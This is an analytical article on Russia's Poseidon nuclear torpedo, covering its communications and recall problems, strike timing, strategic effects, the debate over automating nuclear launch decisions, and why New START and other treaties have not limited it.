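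Submarines can receive signals at greater depth by trailing a buoyant wire antenna that floats up towards the surface. For a Poseidon at 1,000 metres, the wire would have to rise about 900 metres to pick up an 82-hertz signal. Drag grows with roughly the square of speed, so at 70 knots the wire would face about 49 times as much drag as at 10 knots. It would probably break or stream out almost flat behind the craft. To check for messages, Poseidon would have to slow down, come up, or both.

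Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second under water and reaches much farther than radio. But Poseidon's own noise would make an acoustic message harder to detect, and an enemy could hear the message or try to jam it. Horowitz and colleagues note that underwater links generally have short ranges and low data rates, and that longer ones depend on relays at the surface or in the air. The same limits affect Sutton's proposals for stopping Poseidon, which include a network of seabed sensors that would communicate wirelessly over short distances and reach the shore through a floating aerial.

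The most practical way to allow recall would be to have Poseidon check for a recall code on a schedule. It might rise to 100 metres every 12 hours and continue if it received no code. At 70 knots it would cover 840 nautical miles (1,560 km) between checks, and each check would make it easier to catch. Russia has not said whether it has built such a system.

### A strike that takes two days

After launching a ballistic missile, leaders have about half an hour to change their minds before it hits. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that Poseidon, at 70 knots, would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. It would take 57 hours from near Bear Island, on the edge of the Barents Sea, and more than 10 hours from Bermuda.

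These figures appear slightly too high. A knot is one nautical mile per hour, but the distances seem to be in statute miles, which are about 13 percent shorter. The paper gives 750 miles from New York to Bermuda, which is roughly 760 statute miles or 660 nautical miles away. The table shows the published method and a corrected version, at 70 knots and at the lower speed estimate of 54 knots.

| Launch point | Distance given (miles) | 70 knots, as published | 54 knots, same method | 70 knots, corrected | 54 knots, corrected |
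|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark Strait | 2,900 | 41 hours | 54 hours | 36 hours | 47 hours |
| Near Bear Island | 4,000 | 57 hours | 74 hours | 50 hours | 64 hours |
| Near Bermuda | 750 | 10.5 hours | 14 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |

The correction does not change the argument, because a weapon launched from the Barents Sea would still travel for at least two days, or about two weeks at a quiet 10 knots.

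A war could change completely in that time. Suppose Russia launches Poseidon at New York from near Bear Island and agrees to a ceasefire 20 hours later. If the weapon cannot be recalled, it is still 30 hours from its target, and Russia's leaders can do little to stop it. They could warn Washington and reveal the route, but the Americans would have to believe them and then intercept a weapon designed to evade interception. Horowitz and colleagues argue that this would seriously limit Russia's ability to negotiate an end to the war. Launching closer to the American coast would shorten the journey but bring the submarine closer to American defences.

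A recall system would help, but it could fail. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a Poseidon able to receive remote commands may also be more vulnerable to malfunctions and outside interference. In the worst case they describe for uncrewed nuclear systems, a third party takes control of one country's weapon and uses it to start a war between that country and another.

Hackers seem unlikely to take control of Poseidon while it is under way, because the seawater that blocks Moscow's signals would also block theirs. Malware planted before launch, for instance through maintenance software, is a more realistic danger, and removing the radio would not prevent it. Poseidon has no crew who could notice that something was wrong and cut the power.

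An enemy would also have a reason to forge a recall order. Encryption would make that difficult, but Russian planners might still prefer a weapon that nobody can call back. Poseidon's purpose is another reason to prefer one. It is supposed to retaliate even after an attack has destroyed much of Russia's command system, so it would have to keep going if it received no signal. A recall would then depend on a transmitter surviving the war, and a transmitter with antennas tens of kilometres long is an easy target.

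Russia could reverse the default and have Poseidon stop near the coast and wait for a final order to attack. That would be much safer, but an enemy could then prevent the attack by destroying the transmitter. Neither default gives Russia both certain retaliation and a dependable way to stop the weapon.

### Could it wait for a signal?

Lenta.ru quotes Dmitry Boltenkov describing a Poseidon that lies motionless in the ocean until a signal makes it "come alive". That would mean a much longer wait, and there are physical reasons to doubt the idea.

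Covert Shores observes that the drawing leaked in 2015 appears to show no buoyancy system, which a craft needs in order to hover. If Poseidon's reported weight is right, it would sink when it stopped and have to rest on the seabed. The ocean is about 3,700 metres deep on average, far deeper than Poseidon's reported limit of 1,000 metres, so most of the open ocean would be too deep. Poseidon would also need to be in fairly shallow water to receive even an 82-hertz transmission. Shallow seas near Russia would suit it best, and a cable to the shore might replace the radio there.

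Waiting at sea would also change what kind of weapon Poseidon is. Horowitz and colleagues stress that delivery vehicles do not come back, whereas a military can send launch platforms on patrol and recover them. A torpedo fired at a city is a delivery vehicle, but a Poseidon that sat in the sea for months and that a ship could later collect would be much more like an uncrewed submarine.

Positive control is the assurance that a nuclear weapon is used only when the proper authority orders it. While Poseidon is aboard Belgorod or Khabarovsk, a crew guards the warhead, checks any launch order and can deal with a fault. On the seabed it would have no such protection. Horowitz and colleagues write that with uncrewed platforms on patrol, leaders would in effect hand the decision to start a nuclear war to communications links and onboard automation. A fault could also leave a reactor and a nuclear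 warhead for someone else to find. Iran obtained the technology of an American RQ-170 stealth drone that came down there in 2011.

American commanders have been wary of such systems. General Robin Rand, who ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said of the new B-21 bomber in 2016, "I like the man in the loop". Russian officers may be less reluctant. In 2012 a Russian air force general said Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

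Russia's spending on Poseidon suggests that crews will stay involved until launch. Covert Shores notes that a true underwater drone with unlimited range could leave from a pier, which would be far cheaper than launching it from an enormous submarine. Russia has instead spent more than a decade building submarines to carry it.

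## Does Poseidon change the nuclear balance, and can treaties limit it?

Poseidon adds little to what Russia could already do to the United States in a nuclear war. It could matter more in a war at sea, or if American missile defence improved greatly. No treaty has limited Poseidon. New START, the treaty best placed to do so, expired in February 2026, before Russia had put any Poseidons on combat duty.

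### Russia can already hit the ports

Less than two weeks after Putin's 2018 speech, US defense secretary James Mattis played down the new weapons to reporters on a flight. After mentioning the "robotic torpedo", he said, "They can hit one of our port cities right now today," according to the US Defense Department transcript, *Press Gaggle En Route to Oman*. Mattis saw no reason to change the US deterrent and thought Russia was in an arms race with itself.

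Warhead counts support Mattis's view. In July 2019 Russia had 1,461 deployed warheads that counted under New START, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). The planned force is usually put at 30 Poseidons, which would add about 2 percent to that total.

But Mattis was judging Poseidon against the defences of 2018, which he said would not work against Russia. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield, later named Golden Dome, that is also meant to stop attacks by major powers. If the shield worked, Poseidon might reach American ports when missiles could not. A shield able to stop hundreds of Russian warheads is still a long way off, so Mattis's conclusion holds for now.

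### Would it make Russia feel safer?

Poseidon could make nuclear war less likely. If Russia's leaders trusted that some torpedoes would always get through, they would have less reason to fear a disarming attack or to fire their missiles early on an uncertain warning. Horowitz and colleagues accept that this might improve stability, but only marginally, because a torpedo cannot reach inland command centres, missile silos or cities, which Russia would still worry about.

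That limit matters less if the aim is only to deter an attack. New York, Boston, Miami and San Diego are all on the coast, and the prospect of losing even one of them would deter almost any president. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear torpedoes would be more useful against a country whose important targets lie near the sea. Britain is an obvious example.

The submarines that carry Poseidon are a bigger weakness, because an enemy could attack them before they launch a torpedo that can avoid missile defence. Six torpedoes aboard one submarine in port are a single target, and Lemmer points out that an enemy could also track and sink a submarine at sea. Russia already has a larger number of ballistic-missile submarines that hide in the same way.

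Horowitz and colleagues also cite a theoretical objection, the political scientist Glenn Snyder's "stability-instability paradox": leaders who feel safe from all-out nuclear war may take more risks in smaller conflicts. If Russia is more confident that it could retaliate, it might therefore be more dangerous to its neighbours.

### Revenge and fear

Poseidon might reach its target days after the missile strikes had ended. Lemmer reports that some analysts call it a "third-strike" weapon, useful for revenge but not for limiting damage to Russia or ending a war. The Russian military commentator Alexei Leonkov similarly said in August 2026 that Russia would use Poseidon after an exchange of nuclear strikes, according to the state news site Vesti.

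Revenge deters only if the enemy expects it, which is why some analysts see Poseidon mainly as a tool for frightening people. An expert in the Barents Observer, Nilsen's newspaper, called it "primarily a psychological weapon". One can reply that all nuclear deterrence is psychological, and that Russia has spent heavily on submarines it would not need for a bluff.

There is little evidence that fear of Poseidon sways governments. Mattis dismissed the weapon. When the US official Thomas DiNanno later called Russian systems such as Poseidon increasingly exotic, a Russian expert told TASS that this was practically an admission that the United States could not stop them. That reads too much into the remark, and the United States cannot stop a large attack by Russia's ordinary missiles either.

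### Where it could add danger

Lemmer cites Joshua Portzer, a US Navy officer who argued in 2020 that Russia could use Poseidon in a surprise attack on a naval base such as Norfolk or San Diego. The ships in port would be very vulnerable. But this would be a poor way to start a nuclear war, because the torpedo would probably have to travel slowly for weeks to arrive unheard, and American ballistic-missile submarines already on patrol would survive to retaliate.

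A limited strike on land is also unlikely. Horowitz and colleagues describe a strand of Russian thinking in which a small nuclear strike would frighten an enemy into ending a war. A multi-megaton explosion in a harbour would be much more likely to provoke nuclear retaliation. A smaller warhead would reduce that risk, but the United States might still not see an attack on a port or a major base as limited.

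Horowitz and colleagues take nuclear use at sea more seriously. An attack on an aircraft carrier group could kill thousands of sailors without destroying a city, so Russian leaders might find it easier to order. If they made that threat believable, NATO might hold back, or Washington might promise to respond in kind, which would make a nuclear exchange at sea more likely. However, nuclear torpedoes for naval combat are not new, so Poseidon adds to this danger only if Russia has solved the problem of how to find the ships.

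The submarines that carry Poseidon could escalate a conflict even if nobody fired one. NATO navies will want to follow them, and in a conventional war they might sink one. The risk is greater with Belgorod because it also does seabed work. A NATO commander might attack it to protect undersea cables and destroy six nuclear weapons in the process. Moscow could read that as the start of a campaign against its nuclear forces. Horowitz and colleagues call this inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act crosses a line the attacker did not know was there.

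The danger is not new, and NATO navies tracked Soviet missile submarines for decades without starting a nuclear war. But Belgorod's mix of jobs makes a mistake easier. Lemmer raises a related worry about conventional or unarmed Poseidons. A navy that heard a Poseidon approaching could not tell whether it carried a nuclear warhead, although it might have a day or more to ask Moscow.

### How it compares with Burevestnik

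Burevestnik, the nuclear-powered cruise missile that Putin presented in the same speech, is the closest comparison. In *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, Hecla and Kemp (2026) estimated its size by comparing it with familiar objects in Russian videos, including a fire extinguisher and a pallet truck. They concluded that the missile is about 9.5 metres long, flies below the speed of sound, and has a reactor that produces about 4.3 megawatts of heat at cruising speed.

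That figure allows a rough check on Poseidon's speed. A hull of the size Sutton estimates would need something like 10 megawatts of shaft power to reach 70 knots. If the machinery converted a quarter of the reactor's heat into shaft power, the reactor would have to produce about 40 megawatts, roughly ten times as much as Burevestnik's. Putin said that Burevestnik's reactor is ten times smaller than Poseidon's. He was comparing size rather than power, so the match may be a coincidence, but his ratio fits a speed of 70 knots much better than 107.

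Burevestnik is more flexible than Poseidon and can attack inland targets. At the average speed of the 15-hour, 14,000-kilometre flight that Russia claimed in 2025, it could cover 10,000 kilometres in about 11 hours, against 77 for Poseidon. Air defences could shoot it down, though, while few weapons could catch Poseidon. Russian commentators have called Burevestnik a "revenge" weapon too, but Hecla and Kemp do not rule out its use in a first strike, because it could loiter and then attack at a chosen moment.

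Burevestnik also releases much more radioactivity than Poseidon in normal use. Hecla and Kemp think air probably flows directly through its reactor and comes out radioactive. They estimate that it produces more than 5 terabecquerels of radioactive gas (5 trillion decays per second) for each megawatt-hour of flight. At cruising power, a 15-hour flight would produce over 300 terabecquerels, though some of the gases decay within hours. Existing monitoring stations might detect some of the rest. Poseidon's reactor should be sealed off from the sea, so a successful test would leave much less radioactive material to detect.

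Poseidon and Burevestnik are both dangerous to test because someone has to recover the reactor after it has run. In August 2019 an explosion during the recovery of a Burevestnik near the White Sea killed at least five Rosatom scientists. Hecla and Kemp consider a runaway chain reaction the likely cause. Lemmer reports that Norway's intelligence chief told CNN in 2021 that radiation accidents had already occurred.

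The United States once worked on nuclear-powered cruise missiles and gave them up. Engineers tested a full-scale engine for one of them, Project Pluto, in the desert. According to Hecla and Kemp, the projects ended because Congress could not see a clear military purpose, not because the technology had failed. Mattis raised much the same objection to Poseidon.

### The argument about automation

Poseidon also comes up in the debate about how much of a nuclear arsenal should run automatically. In 2019 the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States might need an automated system for retaliation, partly because new weapons, including nuclear underwater drones, leave less time to respond. Poseidon is a bad example, since it takes days to arrive. It would shorten the warning only if nobody heard it coming, and then an automated system would have no warning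 to act on.

Critics of automation point to 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report it up the chain of command. Horowitz and colleagues note that the system displayed "launch" when its sensors had only detected a flash. They argue that showing Petrov the actual measurement would have made it easier for him to doubt the system.

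Automation could still tempt leaders who want their threats believed. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) compares a nuclear crisis to two drivers speeding towards each other. If one driver throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer might similarly force an opponent to back down.

They tested this idea in Britain with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first experiment, 800 members of the public read that Putin had issued a vague warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Each person then read one of two explicit nuclear threats. In one, Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

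Compared with the vague threat, explicit threats of either kind raised the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon from 35 to 56 percent, and lowered support for defying the warning from 54 to 45 percent. Putting a computer in charge further raised people's estimates of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. It also raised their estimates of the chance of an accidental launch by about 13 points.

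A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would have the final say. Participants still found automated threats more credible, but the threats no longer significantly reduced their willingness to defy Russia.

The 117 members of Parliament in the third experiment thought nuclear use about equally likely whether Putin or a computer made the decision (38.5 and 39.1 percent), and saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or found it easier to justify backing down.

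These results are only suggestive. The sample of MPs was small, and the description of the automated threat said British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, which would be hard to establish in a real crisis. The experiments also tested automated launch decisions, not delivery vehicles. If a crew launches Poseidon and it then steers itself, Russia has not given up human control over whether to attack in the same way.

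Once launched, Poseidon would be useful for bargaining only if Russia could recall it, because otherwise an opponent could not stop it by giving in. If Russia could recall it, the weapon would put pressure on an opponent for two days. Horowitz and colleagues cite the US official Christopher Ford, who makes the similar point that if a weapon can wait for a final order, launching it does not necessarily mean an attack is imminent.

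### Why New START did not count it

New START limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. The only missiles that counted were ballistic missiles launched from land or submarines. Poseidon is neither a ballistic missile nor a bomber, so it would not have counted. Khabarovsk, which has no ballistic missiles, would not have counted either.

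Article V of the treaty allowed a party that believed "a new kind of strategic offensive arm is emerging" to raise the question in a joint commission. But it did not oblige the other side to agree to anything, or to stop work in the meantime. The two governments would have had to agree on a change to count Poseidon under the treaty.

In February 2019 General John Hyten, the commander of US nuclear forces, told senators that the United States and Russia should expand New START to count Russia's new weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019). The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) reports that three months later two Trump administration officials cited weapons outside the treaty's limits as a reason it might not be enough.

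Russia was willing to include two other new systems in the treaty, the Sarmat missile and the Avangard glide vehicle. Vladimir Leontiev, a foreign ministry official, said in November 2019 that both fitted the treaty well, according to TASS's *Foreign Ministry*. Russian officials said Poseidon fell outside the treaty and offered to discuss it only in broader talks on strategic stability. The two governments therefore agreed that the existing text did not cover Poseidon, but disagreed about whether to change it.

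Russia could have counted Poseidon under New START without giving up other weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Russia had 524 deployed missiles and bombers and 760 launchers and bombers in total in July 2019. Even if each of 30 Poseidons had counted as one missile, one launcher and one warhead, Russia would have stayed under all three treaty limits. Its reluctance probably had more to do with inspections and bargaining power than with these limits.

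The Carnegie Endowment predicted in 2019 that Poseidon would probably not be deployed before New START ended, even if the treaty was extended, and that proved right. The United States and Russia extended the treaty in 2021 by the five years it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the numerical limits.

In November 2025, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said Russia was open to keeping New START's limits for longer than the one extra year it had proposed, according to TASS's *Russia ready to extend New START limits beyond one year* (2025). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the US and Russian arsenals without an agreed limit for the first time since the 1970s, according to The Insider's *Missing the mark*.

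The treaty allowed only one extension, which both sides had already used, so the Russian expert in the TASS report on DiNanno was not quite fair in blaming Washington for refusing to extend it. Washington could have accepted Russia's offer to observe the old limits voluntarily, but that would also have left Poseidon uncounted.

### Ban it, count it or trade it away

A ban would be easy to write but hard to verify. Inspectors could watch Russia destroy the torpedoes and remove the launch tubes from the submarines, and satellites could show whether Russia was building new submarines to carry them. Hidden torpedoes would be much harder to find, although they would have limited use without a submarine to launch them.

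Testing would also be hard to monitor. A sealed underwater reactor gives off no plume like Burevestnik's, and even a plume may not be enough to reveal a test. According to Hecla and Kemp, Russian stations along the expected path of the plume from the 2019 accident, part of the global nuclear-test monitoring network, went offline after the accident.

Counting launch tubes looks more practical. New START counted a submarine's missile launchers from the day the submarine entered the water, and a new treaty could count Poseidon's launch tubes the same way. Two submarines with six tubes each would count as 12, whether or not the tubes were full. Inspectors would need to see the tubes, but Russia would be reluctant to let them aboard Belgorod, a spy submarine. If Russia built conventionally armed Poseidons, inspectors would also have to tell them from nuclear-armed ones. Radiation detectors might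 struggle with that, because a reactor that had already run would also give off radiation.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Russian leaders and pro-government experts maintain that Russia needs only a very small number of Poseidons and Burevestniks, so the weapons will not draw it into an arms race. If they mean this, they should have little reason to object to a limit of 12.

The third option is for Washington to offer limits on Golden Dome in return for Poseidon, which Russia says it built because of American missile defence. New START's preamble recognised a link between offensive and defensive weapons. But the United States would be giving up a major programme for a torpedo that may not work yet, and Russia would find it hard to verify what American interceptors and sensors could do.

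The United States has tended to want a broader agreement. In 2019 a senior US official called for a new agreement with Russia and China on "all the weapons, all the warheads, and all the missiles", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Talks to Begin Amid Uncertainty*. That would include Poseidon, but it would be much harder to reach than a deal covering a dozen launch tubes.

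### Would the Seabed Treaty stop it from waiting on the bottom?

The Seabed Treaty of 1971, which binds both Russia and the United States, might restrict Poseidon if Russia ever left it on the ocean floor. The treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons, or launching installations and other structures designed for them, on the seabed more than 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast. Skif, the rumoured seabed version of Poseidon, would clearly break the treaty if it used a fixed launcher in the open ocean.

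It is less clear whether the treaty covers a Poseidon that settles on the seabed by itself. When the US Senate considered the treaty, American officials argued that a vehicle able to navigate in the water above the seabed counted as a ship, even while it rested on the bottom. They wanted to protect submarines, but Russia could make the same argument for Poseidon. Critics could reply that a torpedo on a one-way trip is a weapon, not a ship. No court or conference has settled the question.

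The treaty also lets a country put nuclear weapons on the seabed within 12 miles of its own coast. Russia could most easily guard a waiting Poseidon in those waters. Farther out, other countries may observe suspicious activity and ask for an inspection, but they would first have to find a 24-metre object on the seabed.

### Would rules on autonomous weapons reach it?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva for more than a decade, but any rules they agree on might not cover Poseidon. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons, and the nuclear powers would probably resist extending it to their nuclear arsenals.

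The usual definition of an autonomous weapon is also narrow. The US Defense Department, for example, uses the term for weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. A Poseidon that searched the ocean for an aircraft carrier might qualify, but one sent to a fixed point in New York harbour would not, however advanced its navigation.

Pledges about nuclear weapons apply more directly, but they concern the decision to use them. Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not Russia, as having made commitments to limit AI and automation in nuclear command. Even if Russia made a similar commitment, it could have a crew launch Poseidon on Moscow's orders without breaking it.

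Russia has consistently opposed new binding rules on autonomous weapons, arguing that existing international law is enough. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea voting against. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so Russia can block any text there.
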